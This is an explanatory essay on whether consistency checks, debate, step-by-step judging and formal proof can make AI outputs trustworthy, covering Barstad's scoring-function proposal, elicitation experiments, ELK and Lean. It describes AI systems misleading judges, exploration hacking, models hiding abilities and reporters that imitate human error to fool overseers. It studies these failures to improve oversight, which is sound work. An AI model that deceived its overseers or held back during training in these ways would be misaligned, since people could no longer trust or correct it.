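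However, an audience at a magic show knows that coins don't vanish. It can tell that it has been fooled, even if not how, so it knows where to point the camera. People who accept a false claim about an unfamiliar subject get no such warning. Barstad relies on the search for contradictions to provide that warning.

### Rules that people cannot check

Wentworth then objected that a scoring function that doesn't reward contradictions can still reward falsehoods. Barstad agreed, calling consistency "a necessary but not sufficient condition". Barstad's case therefore depends on the restrictions. Wentworth asked why those would help if the people who write them don't understand what they are doing. He also asked how a person could get a superintelligent AI to say when people are hard to fool, or tell whether its answer was accurate.

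Barstad answers that nobody has to read the statement. The AI expresses it as a scoring function, which designers can test for contradictions and against known facts, so they can reject a bad function without understanding what is wrong with it. But they still have to choose the restrictions, and the testing of those choices is only as thorough as the AI systems' searches.

Wentworth criticised a similar idea when another commenter suggested that people could at least check proposed methods for verifying alignment. He imagined the client from the sketch hiring someone to work out how to verify the drawing and then trying to verify that person's plan, when she would do better to draw some lines herself. Barstad's higher levels of testing have one advantage over this approach, though the two may look similar. The client can see for herself when two functions contradict each other, even though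 she can't judge a second expert's plan.

### The leaking bowl

Barstad trusts a function that passes these tests mainly because a function that misleads people about one subject and handles everything else correctly should be harder to build than a sound one. He compares the misleading function to a bowl that leaks only on Sunday afternoons.

For the deception to go unnoticed, the deceptive function would have to be easier to build than the honest one. If they were equally easy, AI systems could build both within the same restrictions, and the designers would notice that the functions contradicted each other.

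This is a good argument against an AI that adds an error on purpose, because the exception needs extra code. It is much weaker if human judgement already contains the error. In the earlier example, two programmers compete to write a short function for the area of a square. If they measure each side with a tape that reads 1% too long, a side of 10 comes out as 10.1, and the shortest program, which multiplies the side by itself, returns 102.01 instead of 100. A program that corrects for the tape needs extra code. If the designers calculate the expected areas with the same tape, the shorter program also looks perfectly accurate and the correct one looks wrong. To discover the error, the designers would have to measure the area another way, perhaps by counting tiles.

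In Barstad's scheme, a scoring function can use predicted human answers without adding to its own code. It can therefore repeat a common human error without getting longer, but it needs at least one more rule to correct that error. For example, if 98% of reviewers accept B2 and 97% accept A3, a function that just requires 97.5% agreement with every step is very short, but it passes only the false conclusion.

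The second search for contradictions might still catch this. Another function could lower the threshold to 96.5% and reject any step that reviewers say relies on an unstated assumption. If they notice the missing assumption in B2 when asked, this function passes only the argument for A, and the two functions contradict each other. But this works only if the question is on the permitted list and enough reviewers answer it correctly. If they make the same mistake again, the AI systems may have nothing to build a better function from.

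Tests with known answers would help if the error also affected a question that the designers could check. Such tests would probably catch errors caused by Simpson's paradox, because a simple computer simulation exposes them. The argument is weakest for errors that nearly all reviewers share, that persist under every permitted question and that affect only claims nobody can check. Claims about how an AI system would behave once it was more capable than its overseers could be subject to such errors.

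### Arguments that do not split

Wentworth thinks the larger problem with Barstad's scheme is that it relies on splitting arguments into parts. He objected to such methods in an earlier post, which he called an uncharitable rant that was harsher than his considered view. One of his examples is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, so together they have, in principle, all the relevant knowledge. Wentworth still expects an owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract. The lawyer may not know which details of the business to ask about, and the owner may not know which ones to mention.

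He accepts that some work divides well, as on an assembly line. But aligning an AI system involves many smaller problems, and a single one that people can't divide could spoil the whole result. His pessimism comes partly from experiments in which people work on a problem in short shifts, each passing it on to the next person.

Dividing the work among many people can also favour catchy claims over true ones. Wentworth imagines someone near the bottom of a huge hierarchy who ignores the assigned question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive enough, each level passes it to the one above. With enough people producing messages, the ones that reach the top may be extremely persuasive whether or not they are true, even if everyone means well. Barstad's networks could favour persuasive errors in the same way, because the AI systems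 that build them search for steps that reviewers will accept, although the reviewers don't pass messages to each other.

One of Barstad's main reasons for doubt is the difficulty of splitting problems. He replies that in his scheme an AI does the splitting and people only have to check the parts. The reviewers could be leading experts, and the process could be orders of magnitude less efficient than ordinary work, because a model would predict most of the reviews. This is a fairly good answer to the evidence from people who divide work among themselves, but it doesn't help with a claim whose arguments can't be divided because nobody can judge any important part without understanding the whole.

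### Instructions that a judge can follow

A judge who understands every statement still needs a rule for choosing the winner. In the 2018 debate game, this rule is an instruction in ordinary language. It must make honesty the equilibrium and reward debaters for improving while they are still bad at arguing. People must also be willing and able to follow it, both early in training, when the debaters make many mistakes, and later, when they make few.

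Suppose that a judge can add only two numbers at a time, and that two debaters disagree about the sum of 12, 15, 9, 14, 7, 13, 10 and 11. Bob correctly says 91 and Alice says 92. Three plausible instructions all fail:

- **Choose the answer that seems more likely.** Early in training, the judge has no reason to believe Bob when he says that the first four numbers add up to 50, so he gains nothing by splitting the list. If the judge later comes to trust whoever answers first, that debater can lie without being punished.
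- **Accept every statement that nobody has refuted.** Whoever speaks last wins.
- **Rule against the first debater caught in a falsehood.** Alice can say 92 and refuse to elaborate. Bob gives her more to attack if he explains his answer, and she gives him nothing.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, has proposed a better rule. If a debater challenges a statement, the rest of the debate is about that statement alone. If nobody challenges it, the judge assumes the debater who made it could have defended it in the time left. Bob can now say the two halves of the list add up to 50 and 41. If Alice disputes the 41, he splits it into 20 and 21, and if she disputes the 21, the judge adds 10 and 11. Alice can no longer win by staying silent, because only Bob has justified his answer.

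Christiano acknowledged that the judge's assumption is wrong early in training, when debaters miss many false statements. He also called it an open question how much a judge can infer from the fact that a statement would survive a debate of a given length, but in his experience this had not been an important obstacle to making debates work. Barstad's scheme avoids part of the problem by having a program combine the reviewers' answers, so no person has to apply a complicated rule, although someone still has to find a rule that works.

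### Human agreement as a source of truth

In a separate discussion on LessWrong, another critic told Barstad that people's ability to evaluate arguments is not a source of ground truth, even under carefully chosen conditions. A system trained to win approval learns what people find convincing, and people find some falsehoods more convincing than the truth. The critic also disliked the rule against supporting contradictory conclusions. People often consider good arguments on both sides before deciding, and an AI that could never offer both would be less useful.

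Barstad asked what the alternative would be. Scientists have to interpret their observations, and someone who runs a program needs a reason to think its output answers the question. Even a proof checked by computer helps only if people are right about what it proves. All of these involve judging an argument. As for arguments on both sides, he distinguishes arguments that make a claim somewhat more plausible from those that show a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and he wants to rely mainly on the second kind. A network could still deal with uncertainty by stating, for instance, that a claim is likely if a certain principle for weighing evidence is correct. Another network could reach a different answer from a different principle without contradicting the first.

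This reply shows that nobody can do without human judgement, but not that agreement is enough. A drug trial can correct a mistake that every doctor made, because its result doesn't depend on what they expected. Barstad's networks can include experiments and programs, which give the same protection where their results bear directly on the conclusion. For other claims, people can agree because they all made the same mistake, and it can go unnoticed.

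### Three questions of fact

Barstad and his critics agree that people make systematic mistakes and that a consistent set of conclusions can be false. They disagree about how much these problems matter in practice, which depends on three questions:

1. If capable AI systems search hard for contradictions and find none, how likely is it that the conclusions are true?
2. Can strict rules still leave room for arguments that support useful, correct conclusions in steps people are able to judge?
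3. When real people or AI models apply written rules to arguments, do those rules stop misleading arguments from winning?

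## Does the absence of contradictions show that the conclusions are true?

A scoring function's conclusions could be false even if capable AI systems find no contradictions in it. The systems may have missed contradictions that a more thorough search would reveal, or the reviewers' mistakes may be consistent with each other, in which case searching harder would not reveal them.

### Consistent answers that nobody can test

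Take 20 yes/no claims that are logically independent, so that the answer to one implies nothing about the others. There are $2^{20}$ ways to answer them all, just over a million, and none contains a contradiction. If designers can test 12 of the claims, they can reject every set of answers that gets any of those wrong. The other eight claims can still have any combination of answers, so

$$2^{20-12} = 256$$

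sets pass every test, and only one of them is right about everything. A search for contradictions can show that a scoring function doesn't support both answers to the same claim. It can't show which of the 256 sets the function supports.

Logical links between the claims would reduce the number of possible sets of answers. If two of the untestable claims can't both be true, that rules out 64 of the 256 sets. If all eight must have the same answer, only two sets remain, all yes or all no. A link to any of the tested claims would then settle all eight.

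However, reviewers have to judge the links, and if they get that last one backwards, the only remaining set is wrong about all eight claims and still contains no contradiction. A correct link to another tested claim would expose the error, because the two links would imply opposite answers. Searching for contradictions is therefore most informative about untestable claims with several separate links to testable ones.

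Designers can also prefer simple scoring functions. A function that guessed by coin toss would pass all 12 tests only once in 4,096 tries, so a short rule that passes probably depends on something the right answers have in common. If what they have in common is being true, the rule should also get the other eight claims right. But designers can mostly test only claims that people can check well, and people tend to be right about those, so a rule that follows whatever people find convincing might pass the same 12 tests.

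### Looking for truth inside a language model

Nobody has tried Barstad's search on real scoring functions, but researchers have used consistency to look for truth inside language models. A model may repeat a popular misconception even if its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, contain better information. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues tried to extract that information without labelled examples.

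Their method, contrast-consistent search, gives the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". It then trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to estimate the probability that each version is true. If the two estimates are $p^+$ and $p^-$, the probe's penalty for that question is

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes uncertain estimates. It is 0.25 when the estimates are 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

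Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can avoid the penalty by tracking any yes/no feature of the questions. For example, a probe would have zero penalty if it answered "yes" with certainty to every question with an even number of words and "no" to all the others. By this measure, all of the roughly one million possible sets of answers to the 20 claims are equally good.

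The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, probes were meant to detect from a language model's activations whether film reviews were positive or negative. The researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word instead. In a more realistic version, the researchers added a statement that an expert called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random, and the probes learned to detect her opinion.

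Another of their experiments bears on Barstad's claim that a system that fails only in specific circumstances is harder to make than one that works. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and every prompt included the same description of Alice, which implied an opinion only about texts on companies. Almost half the probes gave outputs that matched Alice's opinion on those texts and were fairly accurate on the rest. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. An error confined to one subject can evidently be easy to learn if its source is already prominent.

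### Labels that predict each other

Later methods ask for more than consistency between a statement and its negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a whole set of examples as true or false, choosing the labels $D$ that maximise

$$U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D).$$

$P$ is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label when given all the others. $I$ counts logical inconsistencies, such as two different answers to one maths problem both marked as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between $P$ and $I$. The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it.

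Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models on these labels and compared the results with those from contrast-consistent search and from training on labels from outside the model.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Wen and colleagues' method | Training on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
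| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from one person each) |

The method also worked on a task that people do badly, identifying which of two blog posts was written by a man. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, while a model using the method's labels was right about 80%. This is encouraging for Barstad because it shows that a search for coherent answers can do better than human judgement.

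Removing the logical checks often left the best results about as good, although more runs ended with the same label on every example. Most of the method's success came from what the model had already learned about which labels belong together, and the method failed when the model had learned nothing of this kind. For example, when Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, the method predicted this reader's preferences no better than chance.

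Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that much simpler methods do nearly as well on some of these tasks. On the maths and helpfulness tasks, they took a model's first guesses, removed the inconsistencies and trained the model on what was left. The resulting model did almost as well as one trained on correct labels. They concluded that these tasks are easy to do well on.

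They also suspect that the consistency rule for the misconceptions task leaked some of the answers. It forces all the false answers to a question to have the same label, so once a model recognises one of them as false, the rule gives it the correct label for the others. When they ran the original code on the helpfulness task, the labels' accuracy reached about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Without an answer key, nobody could have known when to stop the search.

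*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods of this kind under less favourable conditions. In one test, each pair of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, came with a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The note lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while adding extra punctuation instead usually lowered it by less than 5. In another test, the methods were prompted to judge whether public statements were factually correct, but nearly all of them produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about maths.

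They used fairly small models and replaced Wen and colleagues' search with one that needed less compute but was about as accurate. But they describe the danger that Barstad's designers would face, which is that on questions without an answer key, such a method can fail unnoticed until the failure does serious harm.

All these experiments concern labels, while Barstad's networks have to give a reason for every step. Unlike a probe, a reviewer can reject "Alice thinks so" as a reason. But the most prominent consistent pattern in reviewers' answers may be what people find convincing, and requiring reasons doesn't remove that pattern if people also find those reasons convincing.

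### Whether coherence can pick out the truth

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why coherent answers are often right. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability that a pretrained language model assigns to the whole set, predicting each answer given the previous ones. A more probable set takes fewer bits to encode using the model, so the most coherent set is also the simplest by that measure.

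In the example with 20 claims, a model with no information about the eight untestable claims would give each of the 256 sets the same probability. Each set would take eight bits, so coherence would not favour any of them. If the model gave the true set a probability of 1/4, it would take only two bits and would probably win. Whether coherence favours the true set therefore depends on what the model has already learned. Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee on accuracy that is strongest when the model's expectations are as close as possible to the process that generates the right answers. They stress that this is a worst-case guarantee and doesn't show that coherence works better in practice than other ways of favouring simplicity.

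They call debate an exact instance of coherence optimisation, but they use "debate" to mean two copies of a model rewriting their opposing arguments in response to each other, with no judge to reward either.

One of Qiu and colleagues' experiments supports Barstad's hopes. They asked GPT-5 to solve groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics, sometimes honestly and sometimes with solutions that were "incorrect but convincing". A far weaker judge model assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions. But when they measured how much more probable the solutions in a group were together than separately, the honest ones scored higher. They suggest that a deceptive solution has to avoid true statements that would expose it, so it fits badly with honest work on related problems.

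Nobody had trained GPT-5 to beat this measure, whereas Barstad would reward AI systems for beating his. Qiu and colleagues also claim that staying plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful. That is too strong, because a widely held false theory can also give consistent answers to many related questions. They reply that a pretrained model's existing knowledge rules out most false but coherent views, but they leave open whether it rules out all but one.

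### When human error is simpler than the truth

A preference for simplicity can even favour the wrong answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines this problem. In its main example, an AI system called the predictor forecasts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine on screen, whatever has happened. The predictor may have information about the tampering that people watching the video lack. Developers therefore train a second system, the reporter, to answer questions about what happened by reading the predictor's internal state.

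ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both can be perfectly consistent, and their answers agree whenever people can tell from the video what happened, which covers the questions that developers know how to check. They disagree when someone has tampered with the cameras and people can't tell.

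Penalising complicated reporters may not produce the direct translator, because the human simulator may be simpler, which is ARC's counterexample. The simulator needs a model of how people reason and what they observe, and the size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. The direct translator may need longer instructions as the predictor's model of the world grows more complicated, with no obvious limit.

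Suppose the human simulator takes a million lines of code and the direct translator takes one line for every thousand in the predictor. The translator is shorter than the simulator if the predictor has 100 million lines, because it then needs only 100,000, but longer if the predictor has 10 billion, because it then needs 10 million. A penalty on length that works on today's systems could therefore start to favour the wrong reporter as the systems improve.

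Other penalties have similar problems. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses penalising reporters that would work with many different predictors, since a human simulator needs little from the predictor beyond the video. But a human simulator could avoid this penalty by first checking that the predictor behaves as expected, and answering normally only if it does. Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A human simulator could earn that reward too, by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to vary its answers.

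ARC wants methods that work even in the worst case, so it looks for any plausible way a method could fail. Its counterexamples don't show how often training would produce a human simulator. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that for familiar ideas, such as whether a maths solution is correct, current models can find the truth without much help.

The comparison counts partly against Barstad's proposal, because his scoring functions get human judgement from an outside model, so imitating it adds almost nothing to their length. But it also counts partly in the proposal's favour, because the functions don't have to interpret an AI system's internal state. They only have to separate good human judgements from bad ones, which may take a much shorter rule if the right conclusion has an argument that people can follow.

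An experiment could measure how often scoring functions without contradictions are wrong. Researchers would collect questions with known answers, including many that most reviewers get wrong. They would hide the answers for entire subjects, because a visible answer might expose a function's mistakes on the same subject. AI systems would propose scoring functions under Barstad's restrictions, and the researchers would keep those that passed the searches for contradictions and got the visible answers right, then test them on the hidden subjects. The absence of contradictions would be good evidence of truth if the functions were right even where most reviewers were wrong, but weak evidence at best if they repeated the reviewers' mistakes.

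### Contradictions that the search misses

When a search finds no contradictions, that is partly a fact about the AI systems doing the searching. Suppose that before the search there is an even chance that a contradiction exists. If the search would find an existing contradiction 90% of the time, finding none lowers that chance to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%.$$

If the search would succeed only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%.

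Repeating a weak search helps if the attempts fail for different reasons. If a contradiction exists and each search has a 20% chance of finding it, ten independent searches have an 89% chance of finding it at least once. But ten copies of one model might do no better than a single copy if they all tend to miss the same contradictions.

Buhl and colleagues describe a fault that a search for contradictions might easily miss. An argument can define a term one way in one subclaim and another way elsewhere, so that it looks valid to judges who see only one part at a time. Barstad's reviewers also see one node at a time, although he requires the AI systems to explain unclear terms. A system could probably reveal the problem by using the same trick to support the opposite conclusion, but only if it noticed the trick.

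### The debate safety case

Debate training also depends on how thoroughly the systems search for good arguments. Buhl and colleagues' safety case, from the UK AI Security Institute, imagines an AI system that does AI research in an offline data centre, in runs of around 12 hours that replace one or two weeks of human work. The developer trains the system through debate and has to defend four claims:

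1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the share of mistakes below a set limit.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few mistakes.

The proofs about prover-estimator debate concern mistakes at equilibrium and don't address whether training reaches it. Developers can see when the debaters' rewards stop rising, but this may only mean that the debaters have reached a local equilibrium, where small changes to a strategy don't help but a very different strategy would. A search for contradictions has the same problem. If the best network for a conclusion stops improving, there may be no better one, or the system may not have tried the kind of argument that would work.

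Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might avoid ever using a good counterargument so that people don't learn about it. They want exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up much reward, and they call the lack of robust guarantees a major gap.

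To get this evidence, they suggest that developers could sample many attempts from a trusted model, keep the best, and use its reward as a minimum that the trained model should reach. Developers could also freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, its opponent probably has no strong reply left to find. For Barstad's search, the equivalent would be to freeze the scoring function and train new systems to contradict it. With this approach, developers only need to estimate how much reward a model is missing and don't have to determine its motives.

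In debate training, more exploration helps only if the reward is trustworthy, because debaters may otherwise discover better ways to mislead the judge. Barstad's search is meant to discover how to mislead reviewers, so exploration is useful there even if the scoring function is bad, as long as the systems also argue for the opposite conclusion.

Research on models that hold back is somewhat encouraging. Slides for *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*, a 2024 project on models trained to hide an ability, report that further training easily recovers such abilities. The slides treat this as evidence that models would not succeed in hiding abilities in tasks where people can supply good examples or judge the results. Searching for contradictions fits that description fairly well, since a program can score every attempt. But the slides also warn that naturally hidden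 abilities may be harder to recover than those researchers hide on purpose. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) examined whether language models can resist training by limiting what they try, and evaluated countermeasures.

To measure how good a search is, researchers could give a scoring function weaknesses that they know lead to contradictions, then count how many of these weaknesses the AI systems find with different amounts of computing power. They could repeat the test with systems trained to hold back, to see whether the proposed checks detect this. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, so researchers should also have each new generation of AI systems search the functions that earlier systems passed, looking for contradictions the earlier searches missed.

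## Can correct conclusions still be reached under strict rules?

Strict rules are useful only if arguments for true conclusions can still pass. Barstad's rules require each step to be small, explicit and clear to a reviewer who sees only that step, and some good arguments may fail when split into such steps.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought, a research organisation that studied factored cognition, had people judge arguments roughly as Barstad describes. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert backed the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine the steps. Judges then looked at single steps, without the rest of the argument,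 and estimated how likely each was to hold. A claim passed only if all its steps did.

Ought collected at least four judgements on every step of 49 arguments, which had about four steps each. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than guessing. When judges saw the arguments, the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates.

| A step passes if | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
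|---|---|---|
| nearly the lowest estimate is above 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |
| the 25th-percentile estimate is above 50% | 12 of 24 | 9 of 25 |

The rule in the top row lets one very sceptical judge reject a step. It stopped all but one of the false claims. However, Ought chose it after seeing the data, and few other settings worked as well. Under both rules, at least half of the true claims failed, even though Ought's staff had picked claims to suit this kind of argument.

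Ought then looked at the errors under the looser rule and found that the evidence was ambiguous or indirect for six of the twelve rejected true claims. One review describes a film's heroine putting up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, getting stuck behind a truck belching smoke, and having a novel spoiled by a stranger in a bar. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no single sentence does, and a few short quotations can't reproduce the effect.

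The format also made some false claims harder to rebut. One was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually pleased that the film's artistic treatment of history had spread. Judges overlooked the difference, and the second expert couldn't point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation shows that something is missing. Irving and colleagues had encountered the same problem in 2018, when their honest debater could reveal only bright pixels and so couldn't point to a dark spot. A stricter format can make a false conclusion easier to defend because it also limits honest objections.

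### Solving problems in ten-minute turns

Ought had earlier tried dividing the work of solving a problem among several people. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 volunteer programmers worked on 40 mathematical programming puzzles in the autumn of 2018. Each person had ten minutes, then handed the code and notes to someone new. One participant working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Together, the participants spent 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and solved four of the 40.

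One player recalled opening ten pages of notes and spending the whole turn reading them. Turns went best when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain had 41 players and still failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code. To find it, a player would have had to understand both the puzzle and a long program within ten minutes.

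Goldhaber and Evans warn against reading much into the low success rate. The players had no practice at working this way, many chains were short, and nobody ran a rigorous comparison with people working alone. The players also had to find solutions, whereas Barstad's reviewers would only check steps, sometimes with 30 to 60 minutes for a single step. But the faulty line still suggests a risk for his scheme, because a step can look fine to anyone who doesn't know how the rest of the argument depends on it.

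### Searching for an argument that splits

Barstad wasn't surprised by results like these. He replies that many arguments usually support a true conclusion, and an AI needs to find only one that can be split well into smaller parts.

Suppose that 1% of the arguments for a true conclusion split well enough to pass. An AI that tries 500 unrelated arguments will find at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%.$$

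However, AI systems will search just as hard for arguments for false conclusions. If only one in a thousand of those passes, 500 attempts still succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%.$$

Searching therefore increases wiggle room as well as reach, unless the rules stop false arguments almost without exception.

Barstad also suggests arguing for a method instead of for each result. To support Pythagoras' theorem, an AI could write a program that checks proofs, argue that the program is reliable, and cite its output instead of walking reviewers through a proof. Reviewers would judge a few general rules of inference once, and the program would apply them as often as necessary. Barstad expects many networks to work like this, using "firm" arguments to show what a program does and softer ones to show that people want it to do that.

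### How a proof assistant accepts or rejects a proof

Mathematicians already have programs of this kind, called proof assistants. In Lean, a widely used one, an author writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language. Helper programs can fill in routine parts to produce a fully explicit proof. Nobody has to trust these helpers, because a small program called the kernel checks every step of that proof against a fixed set of rules. Lean accepts the proof if every step follows the rules and the steps together establish the statement. Otherwise, Lean rejects it, however convincing it looks to a person.

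Lean's rules resemble Barstad's templates, except that no step depends on whether reviewers agree. The rules lead from true statements only to true statements. Lean's standard mathematics starts from three axioms that most mathematicians accept, so a false theorem can pass only if an axiom is faulty or the checker has a bug. Users can add their own axioms or leave gaps to fill in later, but a simple command lists everything a proof assumes, including gaps.

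In the calculation above, this lowers the one-in-a-thousand chance to zero, so more attempts don't help the AI. It could still look for bugs in the kernel, so it is a good idea to keep the kernel small and to run a second one written by other people. Obfuscated arguments also fail. If Alice claims that a number is prime because none of ten ranges contains a factor, she has to prove this for each range, which is impossible for a range that does contain a factor.

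Even in mathematics, such strict rules leave some questions unsettled. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. In practice, though, people have more trouble correctly stating what they want to prove than they do with this limit.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

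The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. Suppose someone claims that subtracting one whole number from another never gives a negative result. This is false, since 3 − 5 = −2, but Lean accepts the following proof:

```lean
theorem never_negative (a b : Nat) : a - b ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le (a - b)
```

`Nat` stands for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and Lean's subtraction on these numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 gives 0. The proof is correct and the theorem is true of that operation, but the English sentence is false.

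Bob could use the same trick in the treatment debate. He defines the better treatment as the one with the higher overall recovery rate, Lean confirms that 370/500 is more than 330/500, and it follows that B is better. Anyone who reads "better" in its usual sense will then believe something false.

Searching for contradictions would catch some of these mistakes. If an author's assumptions can't all be true together, Lean will accept proofs of opposite conclusions from them, and an AI can look for both. But Bob's definition is consistent, and nobody can use it to prove that A is better. Someone has to read it and notice that it is the wrong one. That takes far less time than reading a long proof, but it requires some understanding of the subject, which Wentworth's client lacks.

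### Formal proof in 2026

AI systems have made formal proofs much cheaper to produce. In February, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By the summer, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model had found ten results on long-standing open problems, using about $2,000 of computation. The same model then formalised them, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

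In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an evaluation in which it gave a model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, roughly 156 are formalised and people have to check the other 216 or so by reading them.

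OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later and revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts used. A faithful Lean version of the argument would have failed at the wrong sign. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he worries that the unformalised majority may contain serious errors, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only one with a formal verification.

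The Navier–Stokes proof shows a different problem with formalised results. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the proof's Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem stands, but Lean hasn't checked the written proof that mathematicians are studying.

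OpenAI has since claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a mathematically precise sense. The proof runs to 1,147 pages, and OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. With a Lean version, they could skip most of the reading, but they would still have to check that it defines the theory correctly.

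### A trained scorer for proofs in ordinary language

Where there is no formal version, a model could do some of the reading. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to read a proof, list its faults and score it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal one. They used a sample of proofs that mathematicians had already scored. If the mathematicians gave a proof $s$ and the verifier gave it $s'$, the verifier's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$.

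Under this reward, a verifier that gave a bad proof the right low score earned the full reward even if it had invented the faults it listed. To fix this, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's criticisms, trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But these grades came from the meta-verifier, so the verifier may partly have learned what kind of criticism the meta-verifier grades highly.

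The model that writes the proofs also has to criticise and score its own work. Apart from a check on its format, its reward is

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m,$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the writer's own score and $m$ is the grade for its self-criticism. If the writer produces a worthless proof and calls it perfect, it earns nothing. If it admits the failure and explains it accurately, it earns 0.24. A correct proof that it recognises as correct earns 1. The writer therefore gains by admitting a fault, and gains more by repairing it.

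In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the experts. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked any faults it reported. A proof received a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave that score, and counted as correct if no analysis found a genuine fault. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if every analysis misses the same fault, the flawed proof enters the training data labelled as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept it. Lean's kernel doesn't have this weakness because it isn't trained on its own verdicts.

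On the hardest competition problems, the model kept rewriting its proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it ran out of attempts. Mathematicians who graded the best proofs found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. Its proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and when it failed to solve a problem, it usually found real faults in its own proof.

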